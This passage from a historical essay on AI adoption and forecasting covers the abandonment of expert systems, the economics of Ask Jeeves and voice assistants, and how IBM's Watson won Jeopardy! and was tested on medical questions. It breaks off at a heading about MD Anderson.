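XCON and MYCIN are the two most famous cases, which makes them a poor sample. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, studied a wider group. He used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial applications in a 1987 catalogue, and gathered detailed information on each. Over the five years to 1992, companies abandoned or stopped using most of these systems, while about a third continued to thrive. If the rate of loss was constant, companies stopped using about a fifth of the remaining systems each year.

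Some of the systems in such a catalogue may never have been in routine use. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), in *Expert systems*, another Ovum report, noted that in 1987 financial systems described as operational were often still on trial. If the catalogue also listed trial systems as operational, some of the decline Gill recorded was pilots ending. Whether a one-third survival rate is poor also depends on how long ordinary business software lasted.

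A more favourable count comes from the research firm INPUT, which interviewed 40 hands-on users of expert systems, most of them in finance, by telephone in the first half of 1989. White (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, reported that 43% of their applications were in production and 57% were still in development. But "production" included testing, which was more common than full use. The survey also covered only people still using the technology, so it could not measure how many had given it up.

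The third count, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, found records of 440 systems in use in the published literature. Of the papers it drew on, 97% dated from 1986 or later. Companies rarely publish papers about systems they have scrapped, and a paper from 1987 cannot show whether the system was still running in 1990. The survey is therefore good evidence that companies put hundreds of systems into use, but weak evidence that they kept using them.

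Many companies put expert systems into use in the late 1980s, but many of those systems lasted only a few years. A forecaster who counted only launches would have seen rapid growth and missed that most of the systems later disappeared.

### Why companies dropped systems that worked

Gill concluded that most of the short-lived systems had not failed technically or economically. The most significant causes he found were managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from building to maintaining it, or the organisation's priorities moved on. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995) reached similar conclusions in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, published in the same journal issue. Their recommendations included shaping users' expectations and better understanding how a system would affect users' jobs.

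The usual explanation at the time was more technical. Senator lists brittleness, lack of common sense and the inability to learn among the reasons people came to see expert systems as a failed technology. But brittleness does more to explain why the systems stayed narrow than why companies dropped the ones they had. When the AI researcher John McCarthy told MYCIN, as a prank, that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, the program accepted it. Builders knew about this weakness and chose their tasks accordingly. Bobrow and colleagues advised picking problems that took an expert an hour or two, and avoiding any that needed common sense or an understanding of English. Narrowness also limited how useful the systems could be. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that did it perfectly would have saved doctors little time.

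Maintenance is harder to separate from Gill's managerial causes. XCON's rules described products that Digital kept changing, so the program would have gone out of date within a year or two without maintenance. A Xerox project called Darn became useless even faster. It was meant to help technicians repair a disk unit that was consuming 30% to 50% of the repair group's resources. After three months of work on a prototype, the project stopped for another three. By the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board, so Darn's rules were still correct for the old unit but no longer needed.

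Losing developers hurt expert systems more than it would have hurt simpler software. According to White, the same person usually built the knowledge base, programmed the interfaces and dealt with the company's other computer systems. Vendors had hoped that end users would build or modify the systems, but in 95% of the sample none did, and INPUT called the idea a "fiction". When the developer left, the company lost the only person who knew how the rules depended on one another. Gill could reasonably record this as a failure to retain staff, but the loss was fatal to the system because the rules were hard for anyone else to change.

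So the managerial and technical explanations partly describe the same event. Digital could afford a permanent team because XCON saved so much. If a system saved a department the cost of one or two employees, a full-time maintainer would have used up most of the savings, and a change of manager or budget was enough to end the system. Gill's finding still matters to forecasters because it means a good technical test and a sound business case in 1987 did not predict whether a system would be running in 1992.

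### Why the companies that sold them failed

The hardware makers collapsed first. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, and in the 1970s researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer designed for it. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., formed to sell such computers. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis based on press reports and more than twenty interviews, puts the market for Lisp machines at $200 million in 1986, with Symbolics holding 58%.

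Customers will pay a high price for a specialised computer as long as it is much faster at its job. General-purpose chips were improving quickly and sold in far larger numbers, so their makers could spend more on the next generation. Once a workstation from a company such as Sun could run Lisp acceptably, few customers would pay extra for a specialised machine. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 and Symbolics in January 1993. By 1999, one of Digital's workstations could imitate a Symbolics machine in software at about the original's speed.

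This explains what happened to the hardware companies but not to expert systems, which did not need Lisp machines. Digital had already rewritten the language XCON ran in so that it did not depend on Lisp, and in INPUT's interviews, ordinary personal computers accounted for over half of production use. Use was also growing while the hardware makers were in trouble. Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 leading banks in 1988 and found working expert systems in 19. Of the 12 they studied more closely, at least seven had started using their systems within the past year. One French bank had cut the time needed to decide on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. Ovum was optimistic about the industry, and these banks were the most advanced it could find, but adoption was still moving in the opposite direction from Symbolics' share price.

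The software companies had a different problem. The four best known, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, mainly sold shells. Most of the cost of an expert system lay in finding out what the specialists knew, and customers who bought a shell still had to do that themselves. Senator says that customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their field. Q&A had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because Symantec asked customers to teach the program their vocabulary. *AI memories*, written by an analyst, describes Teknowledge's standard demonstration as a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. When the analyst suggested something more serious, the company said it did not have the resources.

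Customers who bought a shell usually needed consultants to make it useful. According to Phillips, this hurt the vendors because a software company can sell another copy at almost no cost, but a consulting company can only grow by hiring, and venture capitalists had invested in the vendors as software companies. In 1986 Carnegie Group earned 90% of its revenue from custom work, and by 1989 it had still not made a profit. Most shells were also written in Lisp, which customers' computer departments did not know, and connecting them to customers' databases took more programming. Phillips says that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s were ever deployed. She offers no count, and the published records and INPUT's interviews suggest she is too pessimistic, but her account of the vendors' finances is detailed and convincing. By Gill's account, the vendors' market also turned out to be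 about a tenth of the predicted size.

### Into ordinary software

Some of the technology survived under other names. According to Senator, Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products because large companies kept their records and transactions in databases, where a separate AI program had to reach them. Shells became cheap tools for personal computers. Neuron Data, a latecomer that sold a shell for ordinary computers, eventually became part of Fair Isaac, the American credit-scoring company, according to *AI memories*. In 1988, Johnson and colleagues quoted sceptics who predicted something like this, with conventional programming tools absorbing rules as "little more than an optional extra facility". Johnson and colleagues disagreed and expected a distinct and growing industry.

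Absorption is difficult to measure because nobody counts the rules inside ordinary business software. Senator's evidence that the name fell out of use is patchy. At a yearly conference that accepted only deployed AI applications, the word "expert" appeared in six of 30 titles in 1989, eight of 21 in 1991 and one of 17 in 1995, but four of 18 in 1996. The absorption of rules into databases also cannot explain Gill's results, since he recorded systems that companies had stopped using. Absorption does explain why the industry seemed to disappear more completely than the technique. Senator calls the end of expert systems disillusionment, but this part of his account better fits his milder ending, realism.

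He concludes that AI researchers should be careful about what they claim, expect AI to be most useful as part of a larger system, and let business problems decide which technology to use. XCON fits the last two lessons well, since it was one step in processing an order and Digital had already tried three times to solve the problem. MYCIN is harder to fit to the lesson about starting from a problem. Its builders also began with a real one, since they had found considerable evidence that doctors often chose the wrong antibiotics, and their program did well in a blinded test. They wrote afterwards that it had been "naive" to think that proven need and proven performance would be enough.

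## Why did Ask Jeeves and the voice assistants win users but not become general answerers?

Unlike MYCIN, which never reached a hospital ward, Ask Jeeves reached users easily because anyone with a web browser could try it for free. It opened to the public in April 1997 and received about 3,000 questions a day in its first month and nearly a million a day two years later. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa later reached far more people. Yet Ask Jeeves largely abandoned its own method of answering questions within a few years, and people mostly used the voice assistants for a few simple jobs such as playing music.

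### How Ask Jeeves answered a question

Ask Jeeves' *Prospectus* (1999), written for the company's first public sale of shares, describes how the site answered questions. The software analysed the grammar and meaning of a visitor's question, then looked for a match among question templates written by the company's editors. For example, it could match "Who is the king of Siam?" to the template "Who is the head of state of Thailand?". The visitor chose from a short list of the closest templates, each of which led to a web page that an editor had chosen and checked. The site also showed results from several ordinary search engines, in case no template fitted.

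Like the paraphrase in Symantec's Q&A, the list let the visitor see how the software had understood the question. It also gave the company something to sell. A visitor who asked for a crème brûlée recipe was offered a second question about where to buy a cookbook.

The software logged every question, and editors used the log to decide which templates to write next. In an interview with The Motley Fool in December 1999, the chief executive called the system "essentially a giant database of frequently asked questions". The company said the database had grown from 30,000 answers to more than 7 million in two years. Editors probably did not write all of these one by one, since some templates had a drop-down list of terms. A single template about the weather could serve every city on its list.

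### The cost of the next question

Ask Jeeves designed its service for the 20% of questions that it estimated made up about 80% of what people asked. This was a sensible place to start, but covering the remaining questions took far more work per use. Suppose people ask 1,000 different questions a total of 100,000 times a day, in those proportions. Each of the 200 common questions is asked 400 times, and each of the other 800 is asked 25 times. An editor who writes a template for one of the rarer questions does the same work for a sixteenth of the use.

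Ask Jeeves expected that once editors had built up the vocabulary of a subject, adding to it would take less effort. That is plausible within one subject, but rarer questions are spread over more subjects. Editors also had to maintain old entries, because web pages moved or went out of date. Search Engine Watch's *Happy Birthday, Ask Jeeves!*, a short history from 2003, reports that some answers became less relevant as the database grew into the millions.

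The same economics applied to the version that Ask Jeeves sold to companies for their own websites. Ask Jeeves' *Form 10-K/A* (2001), its annual report for 2000, calls this work "labor intensive" and says each customer's version took three to four months to launch. The division that sold it had 67 corporate customers in 2000 and direct costs of $20.1 million, or about $300,000 per customer. Those customers paid about $24.7 million. The rest of the division's revenue, $12.3 million, came from the company's own joint ventures abroad. More than 90% of customers renewed, so they seem to have been satisfied, but each new customer required another few months of work.

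Google ranked pages partly by the links that other websites made to them, and it used the words of each link as a clue to what the page was about. Anyone who linked to a helpful page was doing an editor's job for Google for free. As the web grew, Ask Jeeves' editors had to choose from and check more pages, while Google gained more links to help it rank them.

In Traffick's *Move Over, Exclamation Point, Here Comes Ask Jeeves*, a reviewer asked Google and Ask Jeeves "Where is Playa del Carmen?", a question about a Mexican resort town. He reports that Google ignored "where" and "is" and listed the town's own website first, while Ask Jeeves offered to tell him where to buy the film *Carmen* and what happens in the opera. He had expected Ask Jeeves to do better, but this was only one question.

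In a better test, described in *Learning to Find Answers to Questions on the Web*, Agichtein, Lawrence and Gravano put real questions from the log of another search engine, Excite, to Ask Jeeves, Google, AltaVista and their own system, Tritus. Volunteers judged whether each page contained an answer, without knowing which system had found it, for 89 questions in 2000 and 113 in 2002. Tritus had learned from 30,000 question-and-answer pairs how answers tend to be worded. Given "What is a hard disk?", it might search for "hard disk" near the phrase "used to". It ran on top of an ordinary search engine, needed no editors, and did better than Ask Jeeves.

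Unmodified Google had the best results on "how" questions in both years, which Agichtein and colleagues attribute to people linking to pages that helped them solve a problem. Ask Jeeves tied with Google for the best results on "where" questions in 2002, but there were only 15 of those. Ask Jeeves was therefore still competitive on some questions, but ordinary search engines handled questions well enough that people had little reason to visit a special site.

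### More visitors, fewer questions each

Ask Jeeves published both its visitor numbers and its daily questions, so it is possible to estimate how much each visitor used it.

| Date | Users in the month | Questions a day | Questions per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 1999 | 1.9 million | about 1 million | about 16 |
| December 1999 | 5.3 million | 2.6 million | about 15 |
| December 2000 | 11.9 million | 3.7 million | about 10 |

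The last column is the daily figure multiplied by the days in the month and divided by the users. Between the last two dates, users more than doubled, while questions per user fell by about a third. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because the 11.9 million includes visitors to the company's other sites, one of which it bought in January 2000. New users also tend to be less committed than early ones. Still, a forecaster who looked only at visitors would have seen growth of about 125% in a year, when the number of questions grew by about 42%.

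The share price was an even worse guide. The shares went on sale at $14 on 1 July 1999 and reached $64 the same day, which valued the company at about $1.56 billion, or 240 times its expected revenue for the year (InternetNews, *By Jove, Ask Jeeves Rockets On IPO*, 1999). The price peaked at $190.50 in the last quarter of 1999 and fell as low as $1.82 a year later, a drop of 99%, while traffic and revenue were both rising. Much of the fall was part of the general collapse of internet shares, but the company also lost $189.6 million in 2000, including an $82.6 million accounting charge for acquisitions. *Answers Elusive For Ask Jeeves* (Nerney, 2000) recalled that in May 1999 the chief executive had predicted a profit within 24 months. By December 2000 he was stepping down and the company was about to cut about a fifth of its staff.

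### From editors to links to other users

Ask Jeeves had already begun to move away from editors. In January 2000 it bought Direct Hit, whose software ranked pages by which results people clicked on and how long they stayed. In 2001 it bought Teoma, a search engine that ranked pages by links and gave more weight to links from sites on the same subject. By the end of 2004, according to Ask Jeeves' *Form 10-K* (2005), Teoma produced the main list of results. Ask Jeeves still showed direct answers in a box at the top of the page for certain topics, such as weather, flight delays and postcodes, mostly using information licensed from other companies. Google supplied most of the advertisements.

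The internet company IAC agreed to buy Ask Jeeves in March 2005. Daily Research News' *IAC Buys AskJeeves* (2005) reported that Ask Jeeves had 42.1 million American visitors in the previous month but only 5.1% of American searches, against 35.1% for Google's sites. Many of those visitors came to its entertainment and news sites, so the visitor count is again a poor measure of question answering.

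IAC (2005) announced a price of $1.85 billion for Ask Jeeves, after subtracting the cash it would acquire with the company. Other accounts give $2.3 billion, which is probably the value of the shares IAC paid, around the time the sale closed in July, with no deduction for cash. IAC paid about 88 million of its own shares, including those due to option holders, and at about $26 each they would have been worth $2.3 billion.

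Ask Jeeves dropped its butler and became Ask.com in February 2006, then spent heavily on television advertising and sponsored NASCAR, the American motor-racing series. Doug Leeds, who took over in 2009, stopped the advertising and asked users what they wanted. In Xconomy's *Ask.com Rediscovers Its Roots as a Question & Answer Site* (2011), he says that loyal users still came for specific answers and went to Google for everything else. His engineers collected existing questions and answers from across the web, which raised the share of questions with an answer at the top of the page from about 20% to about 60%. He also says that at least 60% of each day's questions could not be answered from web pages, because nobody had written the answers down. The two figures are inconsistent, but under either one a large share of questions went unanswered after more than a decade of work.

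In 2010 Ask.com gave up competing in web search and began passing unanswered questions to its other users. It had 63 million visitors a month in 2011. IAC closed the site on 1 May 2026 (IAC, *A Farewell to Ask.com*, 2026; Quartz, 2026) after deciding to leave the search business.

### The research contest of the same years

While Ask Jeeves was hiring editors, researchers were building systems that found answers in text automatically. Their main contest was the question-answering track of TREC. *Question Answering Techniques for the World Wide Web* (Lin and Katz, 2003) describes a typical system. It first identified the type of answer a question needed. A search engine then fetched documents and narrowed them to a few passages, and a final step picked out a name, date or place of the right type.

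In 1999 the organisers set 200 questions, which they wrote from documents in the collection. For each question, a system could return up to five answers of up to 50 or 250 characters, each with a document that supported it. The system scored 1 if its first answer was right, 1/2 if the first right answer came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on, and 0 if none was right. Its final score was the average over all the questions.

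The rules grew stricter. From 2000 the questions came from search engine logs, and in 2002 a system could give only one exact answer to each of 500 questions. It also had to rank its answers from most to least confident. Scorers calculated the share of answers that were correct up to each position in the list, then averaged those shares. With two questions and one right answer, a system would score (1 + 1/2)/2, or 0.75, if it listed the right answer first, and (0 + 1/2)/2, or 0.25, if it listed it second. This rewarded a system for accurately estimating which of its answers were likely to be wrong, which matters a great deal to users.

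The organisers reported that in the first year the most accurate systems found a right answer to more than two-thirds of the questions. In 2002, the best system scored 83% under the harder rules. START, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system on the web since 1993, had answered millions of questions from the public.

Answering short factual questions probably did not become a separate product mainly because such questions were a small part of what people wanted from the web. Agichtein and colleagues found that only about 290,000 of the 2.5 million queries in the Excite log for 20 December 1999, or 12%, were reasonably well-formed questions. Of these, 56% began with "where can I", which usually calls for a website to visit, and under 6% began with "who". A single day just before Christmas may overstate the share of shopping questions, but even half as many "where can I" questions would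 have outnumbered the "who" questions by more than four to one.

John Lowe, the chief linguist at Ask Jeeves, analysed several hundred million questions from users. In the abstract of his talk *What's in store for question answering?*, he credits the TREC systems with real success on short factual questions but calls the evidence about what users expected "sobering". He thought that many types of question would stay beyond automatic systems for some time. Short factual answers were useful, but search engines could easily show them in a box above the results, so nobody had to visit a different site for them.

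### Siri, Alexa and intent matching

Voice assistants had a better claim to be a new product, because people could use them while cooking or driving. Siri, like Q&A, grew out of research at SRI International, and Apple put it on the iPhone in October 2011. Amazon followed with Alexa in November 2014, on a speaker called the Echo.

Before language models, voice assistants worked mainly by intent matching. An intent is one thing the assistant can do, such as setting a timer. For each intent, developers write example phrasings, list the details it needs, and write the code that carries it out. When someone says "set a timer for ten minutes", speech recognition turns the sound into text, a statistical program picks the most likely intent, another step extracts "ten minutes", and the timer code runs. If the person says "tell me when the pasta is done", the program may pick the timer intent, but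 it has no duration to use.

Intents closely resemble the Ask Jeeves templates. The matching was much better because the software learned from examples and could handle wordings that nobody had listed. But someone still had to foresee each kind of request and build a response to it. Amazon spread this work by letting outside developers add functions called skills, and it had more than 100,000 skills by 2019. Users then had to remember which skills existed and what they were called, much as users of database interfaces had to guess which questions would work.

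The assistants also answered factual questions, from databases or by reading out a passage from the web. In December 2018 the investment firm Loup Ventures asked four smart speakers 800 questions each. Google's answered 88% correctly, Apple's 75% and Amazon's 73%. The testers wrote the questions themselves, so the scores measure what the speakers could do but are weak evidence of what people asked them.

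### What people did with them

Amazon said in January 2019 that customers had bought more than 100 million devices with Alexa built in, and by early 2025 the figure was 600 million. Business Insider reported in 2022 that Alexa had handled about a billion interactions a week in 2018, mostly simple requests for things like music and the weather. That is about ten a week for each of the 100 million devices. The average for devices in use must have been higher, because some of those sold were not being used.

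Logs from people's homes show a similar pattern. Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues studied more than 250,000 commands to 170 Alexa and Google devices and reported in 2019 that the most common uses were music, searches and controlling things like lights. Amazon had hoped people would also shop by voice. According to The Information in August 2018, only about 2% of Alexa users had done so that year, and about 90% of those buyers had not done it again. Amazon disputed the figures.

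This mattered because Amazon sold the devices cheaply and expected to earn money from what people did with them. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, citing internal documents, that Amazon's devices business, which also includes Kindle e-readers and Fire TV, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Someone who used an Echo every morning for the news and a timer may have been happy with it, but Amazon's forecast that frequent small uses would lead to valuable ones was wrong.

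### Facebook's M and the chatbots of 2016

Facebook tried to avoid the limits of intents by using people. Its assistant M, launched in August 2015 inside the Messenger app, accepted almost any request, from booking a restaurant to arranging a delivery. Software handled what it could and staff did the rest. Facebook hoped that the software would learn from the staff and gradually take over. It offered M only to a small group of users in California and closed it in January 2018. Wired reported then, citing one person familiar with the project, that M had never automated more than 30% of its requests. Staff had to help with the rest, so serving more users meant paying more wages.

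In April 2016 Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots built by other companies, which were supposed to replace many apps and phone calls. The Information reported in 2017 that these bots could handle only about 30% of requests without a person. Facebook responded that year by letting developers turn off typing and offer menus instead. In 1983 Thompson and colleagues had recommended much the same thing to builders of database interfaces.

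### Assistants rebuilt on language models

A language model can attempt an answer to anything, so developers no longer need to foresee every request, but they still have to connect the assistant to lights, calendars and shops. The model can also be less dependable than the old code at simple commands. Amazon announced its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025, free to Prime subscribers and $19.99 a month for others. Apple had promised a similar overhaul of Siri in June 2024, but the release slipped past the end of 2025.

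Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026 and said that customers were having two to three times as many conversations with it as with the old version, and shopping about three times as much. These are Amazon's own figures, and people who chose to try the new version early were probably keener than most. Voice shopping could also triple from a very low level and still leave most customers buying nothing by voice. If the old rate was about ten requests a week per device, the new one would be 20 to 30, or at most about four a day for a whole household.

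## What did Watson's win at Jeopardy! show?

Ask Jeeves and early voice assistants could handle only the kinds of request that someone had prepared for. IBM built Watson for *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with questions on almost any subject, so its developers could not prepare for every kind. In a match that aired in February 2011, Watson scored 77,147, against 24,000 for Ken Jennings and 21,600 for Brad Rutter, arguably the two best players in the show's history. IBM soon presented the same technology as an adviser for doctors.

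### How Watson answered a clue

On *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue phrased as a statement, and the first of three players to press a buzzer may answer. A player gains the clue's value for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one, so someone who is unsure often does better to stay silent.

The IBM team began by sampling 20,000 past clues and noting the word in each that gave the type of answer wanted, such as "country" or "film". *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports 2,500 types, of which the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Ask Jeeves's approach of concentrating on a small set of common questions would therefore have left most of the *Jeopardy!* board unanswered. Databases also helped little, because Watson could look up the answer directly in one for fewer than 2% of clues.

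The team instead built DeepQA, software that collects many possible answers from ordinary text and then looks for evidence for each one. The text included encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literature, stored on IBM's machines because Watson could not access the web during play. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of the process with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

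1. Analyse the question. The software parses the clue and finds the part that the answer would replace, here "He". This clue gives away little about the type of answer, except that it is male.
2. Generate candidates. Several kinds of search run over the stored text, and the software takes names and document titles from the results. This produces several hundred candidates, including Nixon. If the right answer is missing at this stage, no later step can recover it.
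3. Filter them. Quick, cheap tests cut the list to about 100.
4. Gather evidence. The software searches again for each remaining candidate, adding its name to the words of the clue. For Nixon, it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
5. Score the evidence. More than 50 small programs each judge one aspect of the match. One counts the words that the clue and the sentence share, and another measures the longest stretch they have in common. Ford and Nixon get almost the same marks from both, because both names are in the sentence. A third program compares the grammar. The clue is about the person who received the pardon, which in this sentence is Nixon, so Ford scores lower.
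6. Merge the scores. The software first combines different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A statistical model then weighs all the scores and gives each answer a confidence, an estimate of the probability that it is right. The model learned its weights from past clues with known answers.
7. Decide whether to answer. Watson presses the buzzer if its confidence in the best answer is above a threshold. According to Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, a report of a talk by the project's leader, David Ferrucci, the threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind.

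Watson did not depend on any single scoring program. In *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) found that the finished system answered 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues correctly. Without any scoring programs it answered 50.0%, but removing one never lowered accuracy by as much as a percentage point. Answering a clue took about two hours on a single processor core. Ferrucci's (2010) slides, *Building Watson*, put the time at two to six seconds once the team had spread the work over 2,880 cores.

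### Precision against the share of clues attempted

Because Jeopardy! players may stay silent, the team measured both the percentage attempted, which is the share of clues Watson chose to answer, and precision, which is the share of those answers that were right. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers the percentage attempted and should raise precision.

Suppose a system faces ten clues worth $400 each, with no opponents, and has the right answer to six of them. Ranked from most to least confident, its first five answers are right, the sixth is wrong, the seventh is right and the last three are wrong.

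| Clues attempted | Right answers | Precision | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (50%) | 5 | 100% | $2,000 |
| 7 (70%) | 6 | 86% | $2,000 |
| 10 (100%) | 6 | 60% | $800 |

A second system might have the same six right answers but meaningless confidence figures. If it attempted five clues, it would on average get three right and win only $400. The two systems have the same accuracy, meaning precision when they attempt every clue, but the first is worth much more to a player. The 2002 scoring at TREC also rewarded confidence figures that separated right answers from wrong ones.

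### From 13% to the match

The IBM team started from PIQUANT, its existing question-answering system, which had ranked among the top three to five at TREC. The team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to *Jeopardy!* and then tested it on 500 random clues.

| Player | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
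| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during 74 straight wins | 62% | 92% |

PIQUANT had scored about 33% at TREC, so a good result on one set of factual questions carried over badly to another. In *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*, Chu-Carroll and Fan traced part of the difficulty to generating candidate answers. A strong TREC system had the right answer on its candidate list for 72.1% of TREC questions but only 39.3% of *Jeopardy!* clues. By the time of the match, Watson's list included the right answer for 87% of unseen clues, excluding special types such as rhyming puzzles, according to Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues in *Finding needles in the haystack*.

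The human rows in the table make Watson look better than it was. Human players could answer only when they beat two rivals to the buzzer, whereas Watson had no rivals in these tests. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) used records of about 3,000 games to estimate how often players tried to buzz, including when a rival got in first. The ten best players tried on about 85.5% of clues and were right on 91.5% of those, so they had the right answer for about 78% of all clues. The finished Watson would have been right on 71% even if it had answered every clue. These estimates come from a simple model of the game, but they suggest the best players still knew more answers than Watson.

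Watson made up the difference on the buzzer and through strategy. A light shows players when they may press the buzzer, and pressing early delays a player by half a second. If three equally quick players all press, each should win a third of the time. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson won about 70% of such races against two top-class players. Watson also bet and chose clues better than people. In simulated games against champions, its full set of strategies raised its chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

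Watson's televised win is weaker evidence of its ability than its practice games and its tests on thousands of unseen clues. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that "a small number of games does not represent statistically meaningful results". In practice games before the match, Watson won 47 of 73 against ordinary former contestants and then, after improvements, 39 of 55 against people who had reached the late rounds of the show's championship. The second record suggests that a win on television was likely but not certain.

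Watson's builders made good forecasts. In an article about the project, Ferrucci recalls that the estimate in a feasibility study at the end of 2006 was three to five years to reach the goal, and it took about four. Before the second series of practice games, Tesauro and colleagues predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of them, and it won 70.9%. Scientific American staff did worse in an informal poll. Half of the 26 polled picked Watson, but none expected it to win by more than $25,000, and it won by more than $53,000. The engineers had fixed rules, a score they recalculated every few weeks and a good estimate of their opponents' ability, and few product forecasters have any of these.

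Watson's best-known mistake came on a final clue, which every player has to answer. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city with one airport named for a Second World War hero and another for a battle. Watson answered Toronto with 14% confidence, against 11% for the correct answer, Chicago. With confidence that low, it would not have answered an ordinary clue. Its builders had chosen not to treat categories as strict rules. They had once restricted answers in a category about months to the usual twelve, and Watson then missed a clue about Ramadan.

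### How the game helped

*Jeopardy!* was hard for a computer because of its puns, breadth and speed, but it also suited DeepQA. Most answers were short names of people, places or things. Chu-Carroll and Fan found that 94.7% of answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so the software could collect candidates from article titles and links without first working out the type of answer.

The team also had a huge supply of past clues with known answers. It used some to train the model and hid others from the researchers so that test scores would not be inflated. It ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, which was possible only because a computer could mark the answers. Even so, when a researcher sorted the test clues by date, Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show made a small change to the game and began writing funnier, odder clues.

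IBM and the show's producers also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed a spoken explanation from the host. A player who gives a wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* loses only points.

### The doctors' quiz

Before the match, the IBM team had begun adapting DeepQA to other subjects. In 2008 the unadapted system answered about 35% of TREC questions correctly. After a few weeks' work and some training on TREC questions, it answered more than 60%, better than the two systems built for TREC that the team compared it with. This was good evidence that the method could transfer to other factual questions if it had examples to learn from.

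The first published test of Watson in medicine appeared in 2013, in a paper by Ferrucci's team. William Hersh, a physician and informatics researcher at Oregon Health & Science University, described and criticised it in *Chapter Nine*, on The Health Care Blog. The questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for medical trainees run by the American College of Physicians. One asked which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease. The team gave Watson medical textbooks and guidelines, trained it on 5,000 of the questions and tested it on 188 others.

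Watson's first ten answers included the right one for 49% of the 188 questions before the adaptation and 77% afterwards, or about 92 and 145 questions. The gain is large, but this measure is much easier to do well on than the one for *Jeopardy!*, where only the first answer counted. Hersh wrote that 77% of the answers Watson provided were correct, which overstates Watson's accuracy, since the other nine answers could be wrong even when a list included the right one.

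Hersh was glad that somebody had finally published a test, because most of what he had seen about Watson was news articles and press releases, some of which said that it had "graduated medical school". But the test did not compare Watson with anything a doctor already had. When he typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the top result had the correct answer each time. Three questions prove little, especially as the researchers had probably picked clear ones, and Google was searching the whole web. Still, a hospital would want to know whether Watson did better than a free search engine, and nobody else could run that comparison because the paper did not include the 188 questions.

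Hersh also objected that no doctors had used the system. The test could not show whether Watson told them anything new or changed their decisions. A commenter on his article imagined a trial in which Watson handled 50 emergency patients and a doctor handled another 50. A reply suggested a better trial, comparing emergency doctors with and without Watson.

### A careful reader in 2013

A reader who knew all this could reasonably have concluded that a machine could now answer short factual questions on almost any subject about as well as a strong quiz champion, and judge fairly well when its answer was likely to be wrong. The reader could also reasonably have expected the machine to improve on a new kind of factual question, given thousands of examples with known answers.

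None of the tests involved treating a patient. A quiz question contains the facts needed to answer it and has one accepted answer, whereas a doctor has to find out the facts, decide which matter, and choose a treatment when several may be defensible. Specialists had disagreed even about the ten cases in the MYCIN test, so an answer key for thousands of treatment decisions would have been hard to write. Staying silent is also less useful in a hospital, because the patient still needs treatment. By 2013 IBM was working with hospitals on products, but its published evidence was weaker than MYCIN's in one respect, because MYCIN's came from real patients' cases.

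A later IBM test measured part of the gap between quiz questions and patients. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) used 500 unseen multiple-choice questions from practice tests for medical exams, each describing a patient. One was about a woman with diabetes, failing kidneys and a low level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Finding the cause requires knowing that low haemoglobin means anaemia, that the kidneys make a hormone needed for red blood cells, and that a lack of that hormone causes her type of anaemia. These facts are usually in different documents, but Watson's method was to find a passage that matched the whole question.

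The medical version of Watson answered 42.0% of the questions correctly. Guessing would have scored about 20%, and a simple text search, which picked the option that appeared most often in the passages it found, scored 30.6%. This partly answers Hersh, because Watson did beat a search engine, though a much cruder one than Google. A new system that broke each case into smaller questions for Watson and combined the answers reached 48.0%. It still chose from a list of about five options, and someone had already written down the important facts about each patient.

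## Why did Watson fail as a cancer adviser?

IBM was already selling Watson to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment while its researchers were still testing it on practice exam questions. Press coverage often confused two separate projects. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston paid IBM to help build its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, and shelved it after more than three years. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a different product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM said 230 hospitals were using by mid-2018.

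### What MD Anderson bought

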